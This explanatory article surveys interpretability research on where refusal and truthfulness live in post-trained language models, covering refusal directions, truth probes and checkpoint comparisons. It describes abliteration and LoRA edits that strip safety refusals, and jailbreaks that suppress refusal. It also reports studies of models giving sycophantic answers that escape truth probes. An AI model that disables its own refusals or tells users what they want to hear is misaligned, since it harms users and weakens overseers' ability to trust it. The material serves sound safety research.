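# Where truthfulness and refusal are stored in the weights of post-trained language models

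## What post-training changes, and what it means to locate a behaviour in weights

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers train one in two broad steps. Pretraining fits the network to a huge amount of text and produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Post-training then adjusts the same network until it behaves like an assistant that follows instructions, refuses requests such as help building a bomb, and ideally reports what it has learned and admits when it doesn't know something. Apart from the format of the prompt, the assistant differs from the base model only in its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets.

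Researchers can subtract a model's weights before post-training from its weights after, then search the difference for the part that carries a given behaviour. They have done this often for refusal and less often for truthfulness. The method requires both sets of weights, and the companies with the strongest models do not publish theirs, so nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models with about 1 to 14 billion weights (or "parameters"). Researchers do not yet know whether the findings hold for the largest commercial systems.

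### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, stacks of similar layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a much-studied open model from Meta, has 32 of them. While the model processes a prompt it keeps one vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, for every token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running state the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and adds its output back in. In a survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues write one layer as two additions (leaving out a normalisation step):

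h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_out = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the state that enters the layer. The attention part, Attn, moves information between tokens. It has several heads, each with its own query, key, value and output matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much a token draws on each earlier token, and the value and output matrices determine what the head copies across. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one token at a time. It maps the token's state into a wider space, applies a nonlinear function σ, and maps the result back down: MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. Llama models add a gating matrix, so papers on them list gate, up and down projections.

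A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, while its activations, the vectors it computes as it processes text, vary with the prompt. Much of the early work on refusal and truth concerned directions, which are vectors in activation space. Researchers usually find a direction by averaging the activations over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. How far a new activation points along that direction is then used as a measure of the property. But many weights contribute to any one activation, so finding a direction does not identify which weights post-training changed.

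### From base model to assistant

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the base model on example conversations with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. Preference optimisation comes next and uses pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model on these pairs, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Many recipes end with further reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The stages overlap, since RLHF is also a form of reinforcement learning.

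Comparing a base model with an Instruct model combines the effects of every post-training stage, so *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the Instruct model from the SFT model, which has been through only the first stage. The starting point of a comparison also matters. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) compares a safety-trained model, RealSafe-R1-7B, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which it calls the base even though that model had already been fine-tuned on reasoning examples. The difference between the two reflects only safety training on roughly 15,000 examples, which is a much smaller change than turning a pretrained model into an assistant.

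### The weight update and the mixed model

Write θ for the full list of a model's weights. The weight update is Δθ = θ_post − θ_base, the post-trained weights minus the weights they started from. To test whether some part of Δθ carries a behaviour, researchers build a mixed model:

θ* = θ_base + α ⊙ (θ_post − θ_base)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and α holds one number for each weight. Where α is 0 the mixed model keeps the base weight, and where α is 1 it takes the post-trained one. Take a made-up network with four weights, and suppose someone suspects that weights 2 and 4 carry refusal:

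| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | −1.20 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| Post-trained model | 0.50 | −0.90 | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| Δθ | 0 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| α that adds the suspects to the base | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Resulting mixed model | 0.50 | −0.90 | 0.30 | 2.40 |
| α that removes the suspects from the assistant | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Resulting mixed model | 0.50 | −1.20 | 0.10 | 2.00 |

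One mixed model tests whether a set of weights is sufficient for a behaviour, and the other tests whether it is necessary. Barez and colleagues call a component sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active, and necessary if removing the component makes the behaviour disappear. By analogy, a set of weights is sufficient if adding its share of Δθ to the base model produces the behaviour, and necessary if removing that share from the post-trained model ends it. A set can pass one test and fail the other. Even in the sufficiency test, the set acts together with the rest of the base model, so it is not the only active component.

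An early form of the formula appears in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023), which calls the method model grafting. There α is 0 or 1 for each weight, and a graft is good if the chosen region is tiny and the grafted model does the task almost as well as the fully fine-tuned one. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) let α take values in between during the search so that gradient descent can adjust it smoothly (0.5 on weight 4 would give 2.20), then round it to 0 or 1 for the final test. They select whole rows of weight matrices, while Zong and colleagues use much coarser units, such as all the MLP matrices or blocks of four layers. Arora and colleagues also start their refusal experiment from the assistant and set selected weights back to their base values. "1% of the weights" may therefore mean the 1% given post-trained values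 in a base model or the 1% reset to base values in an assistant.

The separate effects of weights on a behaviour also need not sum to their combined effect. Suppose a signal passes through weight a in one layer and weight b in the next, so that the output is a × b, and post-training raises both weights from 1 to 3. Transplanting either new weight alone into the original model raises the output to 3, a gain of 2. Transplanting both raises it to 9, a gain of 8 that cannot be fairly divided between a and b.

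Many fine-tuning runs restrict Δθ from the start. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a weight matrix W and learns an update BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide, so that the new matrix is W + BA. Their shared inner dimension r caps the rank of the update, which is the number of independent directions along which it can act. With r = 1, every row of the update is a multiple of the single row in A. For example, the column (1, 2) times the row (3, 4) gives the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has nearly 17 million weights, a rank-32 update has only 262,144 trained numbers. A low-rank update can still change many weights. The rank-1 example above changes all four entries, and when Arora and colleagues used rank-32 LoRA to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to stop refusing, 45% of its weights changed.

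### Truth signals, honesty and accuracy

People use "truthfulness" to mean at least three properties of a model, and training can change one without changing the others.

An internal truth signal is a pattern in the activations that separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. Du and colleagues obtain one by showing a model plain statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and subtracting the mean activation on the false statements from the mean on the true ones. Honest reporting means that the model's output agrees with such signals, whereas accuracy means that the output is right about the world.

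*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines the last two compactly. Let B be the model's belief, S its statement and T the truth. A lie is a statement with S ≠ B, made so that the receiver will accept S. Inaccuracy is B ≠ T. A model that learned a wrong date and repeats it is honest but inaccurate. If a model drafts a press release denying a fault it would acknowledge when asked neutrally, it is dishonest, however accurate its beliefs are. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) and honesty under pressure fell (−0.60). Newer models have long since replaced these, but the result is enough to show that a score for one property cannot substitute for a score for the other.

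Some definitions of honesty include factual accuracy. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines honesty as the capacity to state both what a model believes and what is factually accurate, so by this definition teaching a model more facts makes it more honest.

Ren and colleagues infer B from the model's answers, not from an internal signal. They ask about the same proposition three times in neutral wording and check that the answers agree, so a model that gave the same falsehood to the neutral question would pass as honest. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, might catch that case. But as Barez and colleagues stress, a probe shows that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no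 insight at all into what a system assesses as true.

### Recognising harm, refusing, and not knowing

Zong and colleagues define refusal as an explicit rejection that results from recognising harmful or unethical implications in the request. This definition combines a judgement with an action, but either can occur without the other. In experiments on chat models, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found the judgement of harm mainly at the last token of the user's instruction, and the signal for refusal at the end of the formatting tokens that follow it.

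For the causal test, the experimenters took a harmless request and appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed the model's answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Without the appended question, adding either direction makes the model refuse the request. A model can therefore refuse something it does not internally classify as harmful, and an edit that stops refusals may leave its recognition of harm intact.

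Declining to answer because the answer is unknown, as in "I don't know who won that match", is honest reporting and differs from refusing a request because it is dangerous. But a model may open with "I'm sorry, I can't" in both cases. Whether the same weights produce both behaviours is an empirical question, and answering it requires a score that distinguishes them.

### How researchers score these behaviours

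The simplest way to score refusal is to match keywords. Du and colleagues count a response as a refusal if a phrase such as "I can't" or "I am sorry" appears at its start. This is fast and repeatable, but it counts an apology followed by full instructions as a refusal, misses refusals in unexpected words, and cannot distinguish declining out of caution from not knowing the answer.

The alternative is a judge model, a second language model that grades the answers. Arora and colleagues use a small one that rates, from 1 to 5, how helpful a reply to a harmful request is. This measures harm, which isn't quite the same as measuring refusal, because a garbled reply also gets a low rating. Judges can also score admissions of ignorance. In *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), a set of Dutch-language tests for government use, the judge checks whether the model acknowledged its limits instead of confidently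 making something up. Judges make mistakes. When Ren and colleagues relabelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched those from their automatic pipeline 86.4% of the time, so differences of a few points may not be real. Zong and colleagues checked all their answers by hand, with at most 30 prompts per condition in their main experiments.

Internal signals need a different measure, such as probe accuracy, which is the share of examples that a probe classifies correctly at a fixed threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Barez and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues exceeded 99% AUROC at detecting when a deliberately planted bad behaviour was about to appear, using a direction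 built from prompts unrelated to that behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. Such separation makes detection easier, but it also means that a high AUROC can be very weak evidence about the mechanism.

A model's refusal rate on harmful requests means little without its rate on harmless ones, because a model that rejects everything also refuses 100% of harmful prompts. A model that refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts and 5 of 100 harmless ones has learned to distinguish them, while one that refuses 95 and 60 has mostly learned to refuse regardless of the request. Some benchmarks therefore pair similarly worded requests, such as how to kill a computer process and how to kill a neighbour, and count refusals of the first as over-refusal. A low refusal rate can also be misleading, since a model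 too damaged to write a sentence does not refuse either. Arora and colleagues therefore also test mathematics, instruction-following and general knowledge.

The score also depends on the choice of prompts. For their harmful sets, Zong and colleagues keep only prompts that the safety-trained model refuses and its counterpart answers, so the two models score 100% and 0% by construction. A mixed model's score is therefore the share of that gap it closes, not its refusal rate for ordinary harmful requests.

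### Computed, stored, or open to change

The claim that refusal "is in" layer 10 could mean that the model computes refusal there, that training stored it there, or that editing that layer can change it. Different experiments provide evidence about each of these possibilities.

Computation happens during a run, at particular layers and tokens, and the standard way to locate it is activation patching. Du and colleagues feed a model a false statement and replace its internal state at one layer and token with the state recorded from a matching true statement. They check whether the answer moves from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", and repeat this for every position.

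The same weight matrices act on every token, so weights have no token position, and a finding such as "the last token at layer 12" does not identify any weights. The vector at that point is the sum of everything the earlier layers added, including what attention carried over from other tokens. Du and colleagues found that post-training leaves the truth direction largely unchanged and changes the refusal direction, but this does not identify the weights responsible either. Transplants do address storage, but Zong and colleagues state that their experiments show where safety-relevant information is stored, not how the model computes with it.

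An edit can also succeed in places where post-training stored nothing in particular. Abliteration removes the refusal direction from the matrices that write to the residual stream, so that they can no longer write along it. In Arora and colleagues' comparison, it altered 28% of the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model and removed most refusals. That does not mean refusal occupies 28% of the weights, since the edit blocks the signal wherever it comes from. Conversely, Barez and colleagues, citing 2023 work by Hase and colleagues, warn that even a mechanism with good causal evidence may not give reliable control, in part because other components can take over when one fails.

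## Comparing truth and refusal signals before and after post-training

The easiest way to study post-training is to run a base model and its assistant on the same prompts and compare their activations. If a signal already exists in the base model, post-training did not have to create it, and the new behaviour must come from something else, such as a stronger signal or later weights that process it differently. Du and colleagues made such a comparison and found that the truth direction survives post-training and the refusal direction changes, although it isn't clear that the base model's "refusal direction" measures refusal at all.

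### Computing a direction, adding it and ablating it

Most later work follows a recipe that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) set out in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran each chat model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at every layer, at each of the formatting tokens that follow the instruction. For one layer and one token position, let μ be the mean activation on the harmful instructions and ν the mean on the harmless ones. The direction is

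r = μ − ν

and r̂ is the same vector scaled to length 1. Activation addition pushes a prompt towards the harmful average, and directional ablation deletes whatever part of the activation points along r̂:

addition: x′ = x + r

ablation: x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with μ = (4, 3) and ν = (1, −1). Then r = (3, 4) and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). An activation x = (5, 5) has a component of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 along r̂. Ablation removes that component, leaving (0.8, −0.6). Arditi and colleagues added r only at the layer it came from, but ablated it at every layer and token so that later layers could not restore the signal.

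This gives one candidate per layer and position, and they kept the one whose ablation most reduced refusal on a separate set of prompts. It also had to induce refusal when added, leave the model's output on harmless prompts nearly unchanged when ablated, and come from the first 80% of the layers. A refusal direction is therefore selected for its effect on behaviour. A base model that rarely refuses has little refusal to reduce, so the procedure has little basis for choosing a candidate.

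Abliteration, described earlier, performs the same ablation by editing the weights. It replaces each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW. Because W′ adds nothing along r̂, a stream with no component along r̂ before a write has none afterwards, so the weight edit is mathematically equivalent to ablating the activations.

### From one refusal direction to several

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ablating the refusal direction cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 1%, and the share of answers that a safety classifier rated safe from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, and the refusals often included a reason. For example, when asked to list the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B produced a refusal stating that yoga could be dangerous.

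The weight edit did not always work this well. The edited Llama-2-7B complied with 79.9% of the harmful requests in a standard test set without a system prompt, but with 22.6% when given its default system prompt, which asks for safe answers. Evidently the model could still produce some safe answers after the edit. Qwen models behaved much the same with or without their system prompts.

The edit also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. All 13 edited models dropped by between 1.0 and 5.9 points, while scores on most other benchmarks barely changed. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct disputed the premise, while the edited one speculated about the government's motives. Arditi and colleagues suggest that safety training shapes answers to TruthfulQA questions because many concern conspiracies and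 stereotypes. They did not measure an internal truth signal, so the drop does not show that the edit damaged one.

They called their result an existence proof, and later work has found more such directions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models it tested, where a cone is a region of activation space in which every vector controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions for safety refusals were similar to each other, but they differed from the directions for refusals because the model lacked an ability or the request was too vague. Steering with any of the 11 still produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, so geometrically different directions can have nearly the same effect.

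The separation of harmfulness from refusal, described earlier, also complicates the single-direction account of refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, summarises that work as showing that a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Arditi and colleagues had acknowledged that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger".

### Truth directions in plain statements

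Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, had already used the same subtraction on true and false statements. They gave Llama-2 models simple claims about cities, Spanish vocabulary and the sizes of numbers. The resulting vector θ points from the false average to the true one. They used it as a probe, p(x) = σ(θᵀx), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a value above 0.5 counts as "true".

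Such a probe might only detect likely text. Marks and Tegmark tested this with negated statements, which can be likely but false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, Llama-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. Across negated statements about Spanish translations, the correlation between truth and probability was −0.89. Probes they trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets like these, whereas truth probes generalised well across topics in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models.

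They then added or subtracted the direction to test whether the model would treat false statements as true and true statements as false. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels the altered statements as confidently as it labels genuine ones. In Llama-2-13B, the difference-in-means direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for turning false to true and 0.97 for turning true to false. A direction from logistic regression on the same data classified statements about equally well but scored only 0.33 and 0.52.

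The direction for likely text was a poor truth classifier overall, but it still scored 0.70 and 0.54 at changing the model's answers. This may be because truth and likelihood correlated at 0.95 on the statements used for that test. Still, the result shows that a vector can change an answer without being a good measure of the property that seems to change. Marks and Tegmark also note that statements this simple can't be used to distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

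One experiment gives a reason to expect a truth signal before any post-training. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tend to appear beside other true statements, and false ones beside other false ones. The network first memorised individual facts, then slowly learned to separate true from false along a direction, because identifying whether the surrounding text was true or false helped predict what came next.

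### Truth before and after post-training

Du and colleagues directly compared truth and refusal signals in the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 with those in each model's Instruct and SFT versions. The SFT versions were fine-tuned on the open Tulu datasets. The Llama SFT model was trained from the same base as Meta's Instruct model and is not an intermediate stage of it.

They first compared where the base and Instruct models draw on factual knowledge. They averaged the results of the patching experiment described earlier over many pairs of true and false statements to map the influential positions, which were mostly at the subject, the object and the last token. The base and Instruct maps had a correlation above 0.98 on all seven datasets in both model families. One dataset consisted of facts from the Tulu training data, so the positions stayed nearly the same even for facts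 that post-training covered.

The SFT maps matched slightly less well, with correlations down to 0.97 and one of −0.08, where the Mistral SFT model could hardly do the task and gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78% on false statements. The maps are also coarse, because Du and colleagues set the lower half of the range to zero and rounded the rest to steps of 0.1. Even after this rounding, a base and an Instruct map could differ by 0.5 at a single position. The correlations show that the same few regions matter in both models, but they don't show that the models compute the same thing there.

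States patched from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, but patching in the other direction often failed. Post-training seems to have kept the old representations usable while adding new ones that do not work in the base model.

Du and colleagues computed a truth direction in each model and found that the directions had high cosine similarity, meaning they point almost the same way. They then trained probes on five datasets and tested them on a sixth, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table compares the Instruct model's own probe and direction with the base model's.

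| Held-out dataset | Accuracy, Instruct probe | Accuracy, base probe | Steering effect, Instruct direction | Steering effect, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.65% | 95.91% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 95.18% | 98.94% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.73% | 92.18% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.75% | 96.46% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Element symbols | 96.18% | 95.13% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
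| Scientific facts | 82.47% | 80.86% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The steering effect is the share of the possible change that the intervention achieves. For false statements, it is (P̃ − P)/(1 − P), where P is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) before steering and P̃ is the same average after steering. If the average rises from −0.9 to 0.8, the effect is 1.7/1.9, or about 0.89.

The base model's probe outperforms the Instruct model's own probe on three of the six datasets, and steering with its direction works slightly better on five. Mistral's base and Instruct models gave similar results, but its SFT model classified these statements at chance level, so Du and colleagues dropped it. There is good evidence that the truth signal survives post-training, at least for short factual statements in models of this size. Some probes for whether a model knows an answer also still work after fine-tuning, but none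 of these results test whether a model reports honestly.

### Refusal before and after post-training

For refusal, Du and colleagues took harmful prompts from a benchmark called AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They ablated each direction on 100 harmful prompts and added it on 100 harmless ones. These are the results for the Llama-3.1-8B family, as shares of prompts refused:

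| Model tested | Direction used | Harmful prompts, direction ablated | Harmless prompts, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Base | Base | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| SFT | None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| SFT | SFT | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SFT | Base | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Instruct | None | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Instruct | Instruct | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Instruct | SFT | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| Instruct | Base | 0.95 | 0.08 |

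The results are clearest in the Instruct rows, where ablating the model's own direction nearly abolishes refusal, ablating the SFT model's direction removes most of it, and ablating the base model's direction does almost nothing. Du and colleagues also found a very low cosine similarity between the base direction and the other two, and concluded from both findings that post-training changes the refusal direction.

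The SFT results are less clear. Adding the base direction makes the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless prompts, a higher rate than the same vector produces in the base model. Ablating the base direction has no effect on the SFT model, but ablating the SFT model's own direction still leaves refusal at 79%. The failed ablation is therefore weak evidence that the direction changed, since no direction tested on this model removed most of its refusals.

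Du and colleagues call the 0.85 abnormal. They suggest that the SFT model is easily made to refuse and that preference optimisation may later have reduced this tendency in the Instruct model. Because the two models were fine-tuned separately from the same base model, on different data, comparing them can't isolate the effect of preference optimisation.

Partial overlap between the base direction and the one the post-trained model uses could also produce results like these. Let θ now be the angle between them. Ablating the base direction removes a fraction cos²θ of a signal along the post-trained direction, while adding the base direction pushes along the post-trained one in proportion to cos θ. At a cosine of 0.3, ablation removes only 9% of the signal, but addition still gives 30% of the push that adding the post-trained direction would. A model close to its refusal threshold might respond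 to addition but not to ablation. The Instruct model responds to neither, so partial overlap explains at most part of the table.

Two other families gave mixed results. In Gemma-2-9B, ablating the base direction lowered refusal only from 0.98 to 0.87, while ablating the chat model's own direction lowered it to 0.00. In Qwen-1.5-0.5B, ablating the base direction lowered refusal from 0.85 to 0.13, close to the 0.04 reached with the chat model's own direction. Du and colleagues count both as failures of transfer, but the Qwen ablation looks more like a success. Adding the base direction to the Qwen model worked less well. It made the model refuse 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 68% for the model's own direction.

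### Does a base model's direction measure refusal or harmfulness?

A chat model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts and answers nearly all the harmless ones, so subtracting one average from the other mixes the recognition of harm with the decision to refuse. The Llama base model did not refuse 79% of the harmful prompts, so its direction must mostly reflect other differences between the two sets, such as harmfulness, topic and wording. Even base models without alignment training separate harmful from harmless prompts internally.

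Arditi and colleagues checked whether the chat model's refusal direction was already present before post-training. In four model families, the base model's activations had high cosine similarity with this direction on harmful prompts and low similarity on harmless ones, much like the chat model's activations. The researchers concluded that safety training repurposes an existing representation. That representation could encode harmfulness, which post-training connects to refusal.

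The low cosine similarity in Du and colleagues' comparison is hard to interpret for a related reason. All three Llama directions come from layer 11, but from different tokens: the last token of the prompt for Instruct, the second from last for SFT and the fourth from last for the base model. In the short template they used for the base model, the fourth token from the end falls at or near the end of the user's instruction, where the harmfulness signal described earlier is found, rather than the refusal signal. Some of the apparent change could therefore come from comparing a harmfulness signal with a refusal signal.

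However, base models do sometimes refuse. In the 2024 post *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane and colleagues found that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. For Qwen-1.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B, the chat model's refusal direction could induce and suppress refusal in the base model. Transfer from chat to base therefore worked in a model family where Du and colleagues found that transfer from base to chat mostly failed. One possible reason is that the chat direction isolates a component that affects refusal in both models, while the base direction mixes it with other differences between the prompts.

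Recent base models may refuse partly by imitation, because their pretraining data may include conversations with assistants or text written by other models. LLaMA-1-7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT, still refused about half of the harmful requests, but ablating a refusal direction barely changed that rate. A base model's refusal rate also depends partly on the prompt. A test that followed *Base LLMs Refuse Too* used Pythia-12B, which was trained on the Pile, a public text collection. The model refused 13% of harmful requests with a bare template and 100% after a system prompt describing a helpful assistant, although many of those refusals gave incompetence as the reason.

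Sorting prompts by whether the model refused would help. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) computes its direction by subtracting the average over prompts the model did not refuse from the average over prompts it did. In a base model, an even cleaner contrast would be between harmful prompts it refuses and harmful prompts it answers, which would hold harmfulness roughly constant. Without such a test, the claim that post-training changes the refusal direction is too strong. The data support the narrower claim that the harmful-minus-harmless direction from a base model is usually a poor tool for controlling refusal in the assistant trained from it.

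### Sycophancy moves away from other falsehoods

The finding that truth signals survive also has limits. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied several kinds of truth, including definitions, empirical facts, logic and facts within fiction. They also studied sycophantic lying, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. To collect these lies, they asked a model multiple-choice science questions, then asked again with a biography of an expert who endorsed a particular answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct did this 8.5% of the time.

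Probes trained on one plain kind of truth worked well on the others but poorly on sycophancy, and the gap was wider after post-training. In the base versions of the 70B and 8B Llama models, these probes detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

A probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all the kinds together still worked well in the chat models, so information about sycophantic lying had not disappeared, but it had become less aligned with the signal for plain falsehood. This is compatible with Du and colleagues' result, because the direction for plain statements can stay the same while the representation of sycophancy moves away from it. A base model's truth probe used to monitor an assistant could therefore stay accurate on facts about cities but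 miss a lie told to please the user.

The evidence has weak points. In two Qwen models, the separation appeared only when the experimenters constrained the probes more strongly during fitting. The starting AUROC of 0.74 is also modest. Ying and colleagues suggest that the change may explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they did not reverse it to see whether sycophancy fell.

Their work also bears on how to compare directions. Ordinary cosine similarity treats every dimension alike, but activations vary mostly along fewer than 100 directions in a space of 8,192. They instead weighted each dimension by how much the data vary along it:

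cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √((aᵀΣa)(bᵀΣb))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. If the probes are a = (1, 10) and b = (1, −10), and the data has a variance of 100 in the first dimension and 0.01 in the second, the ordinary cosine is −0.98, which makes the probes look nearly opposite. The weighted cosine is +0.98, because the data hardly varies in the dimension where the probes differ, so that dimension has little effect on what either one detects. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine accounted for 56%. A low ordinary cosine between two models' refusal directions is therefore weak evidence by itself that the directions work differently, and the steering results deserve more weight.

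### Tracing the circuits behind two directions

Steering shows that a model responds to a vector, but not whether the model uses that vector without steering. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) investigated this question for refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They treated the model as a graph whose edges carry the output of one component, such as an attention head or MLP, to another. They then looked for the edges that build up the signal along a vector's direction and, separately, the edges that carry a steering intervention to the output.

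They scored a set of edges C by its faithfulness:

F(C) = (m(C only) − m(corrupt)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupt))

Here m is the quantity of interest, "clean" is the normal run, "corrupt" is a run with the signal removed, and "C only" is a run that keeps normal values only on the edges in C. A faithfulness of 1 means those edges alone restore m to its clean value.

Just 699 of 260,956 candidate edges rebuilt the refusal signal at layer 15 with a faithfulness of 98.8%. In another test, disabling the 3,000 highest-scoring edges lowered a log-odds measure of refusal from 4.9 to −9.7. Restoring only the component along the refusal direction raised it to 4.1, recovering 94% of the drop. This is much stronger evidence than steering alone that the direction carries the model's own refusal signal, at least for that measure and that way of damaging the model.

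The results for sycophancy were different. Steering through a set of 2,998 edges lowered a judge's sycophancy score from 80.2 to 39.4, almost as much as steering the whole model, which lowered it to 38.7. But no compact connected set of edges both rebuilt the signal and strongly affected the behaviour. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also replaced parts of the activations in a sycophantic run with those from a run under the opposite instruction. Replacing only the component along the steering direction removed 30% of the model's preference for the sycophantic answer, while replacing the whole state at that layer removed 81%. Steering along the direction can therefore change sycophancy, but most of the natural behaviour depends on something else. A search for sycophancy weights that started from this direction could miss many of the weights involved.

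### From activations to weights

None of these measurements identifies which weights post-training changed. Suppose refusal depends on the product z × w, where z is the strength of a signal along some direction and w is a weight applied to that signal in a later layer. If the base model has z = 2 and w = 0.1, the product is 0.2. If post-training raises w to 3 and leaves z unchanged, the product is 6, but comparing activations at the earlier layer would show no difference.

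In Du and colleagues' table, adding the same base-model vector at the same layer raised refusal of harmless prompts to 59% in the base model, 85% in the SFT model and only 8% in the Instruct model. Later weights may respond to the vector differently in each model. But earlier weights also determine how close each model already is to refusing, and the prompt templates differ too, so the experiment cannot show whether the earlier or later weights cause the difference.

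A changed direction is just as hard to trace, because any earlier layer could have shifted it. A circuit narrows the search to certain paths through the post-trained model, but Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu did not compare their circuit with a base model. Some of the edges that carry refusal may have carried the same signal before post-training, and the weights at either end may have hardly changed.

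## Which stage of training writes the behaviour

Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training, so researchers can test a model after each stage of post-training. For a recipe of SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning (RL), the weight update splits into three parts:

Δθ = (θ_SFT − θ_base) + (θ_DPO − θ_SFT) + (θ_RL − θ_DPO)

If a behaviour first appears in the DPO checkpoint, some of the weight changes made during DPO must help produce it. The test has to stay the same at every checkpoint, because otherwise the effect of a new prompt format could be mistaken for a new behaviour.

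Researchers can also compare siblings, which are models trained from the same base with different recipes, such as Du and colleagues' SFT and Instruct versions of Llama. A behaviour that siblings share may come from the base, but any difference between them must come from their separate training.

### Testing sycophancy with a planted answer

Huang and Cai (2026) made both comparisons for sycophancy, a failure of honest reporting, in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining, across 30 lineages. A lineage is the training path that leads to one released model.

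Each trial starts with a short first-person story. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The user asks whether the narrator's action was morally wrong or acceptable. Huang and Cai write the assistant's first answer themselves and test every story with each verdict. The user then states the opposite opinion, challenges the answer ("Are you sure?"), or makes a neutral remark about having looked at the question again. Finally, the model gives a second verdict, which Huang and Cai read from the probabilities of "wrong" and "acceptable".

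Their main measure of yielding is

S = average over both planted verdicts of [flip(opposing opinion) − flip(neutral remark)]

where flip is the probability that the second verdict differs from the planted one. The neutral remark is a necessary control. At the end of OLMo-3 7B's first pretraining stage, the model abandoned the planted verdict 46% of the time without any pressure. (OLMo is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes many intermediate checkpoints.)

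Planting the verdict gives every checkpoint the same starting point, but the model may never have agreed with that verdict. A model that abandons a planted "acceptable" in the peanut story may be correcting an error. The test therefore measures how much an answer depends on social pressure, which isn't quite the same as lying as Ren and colleagues define it.

### Most models yield before post-training

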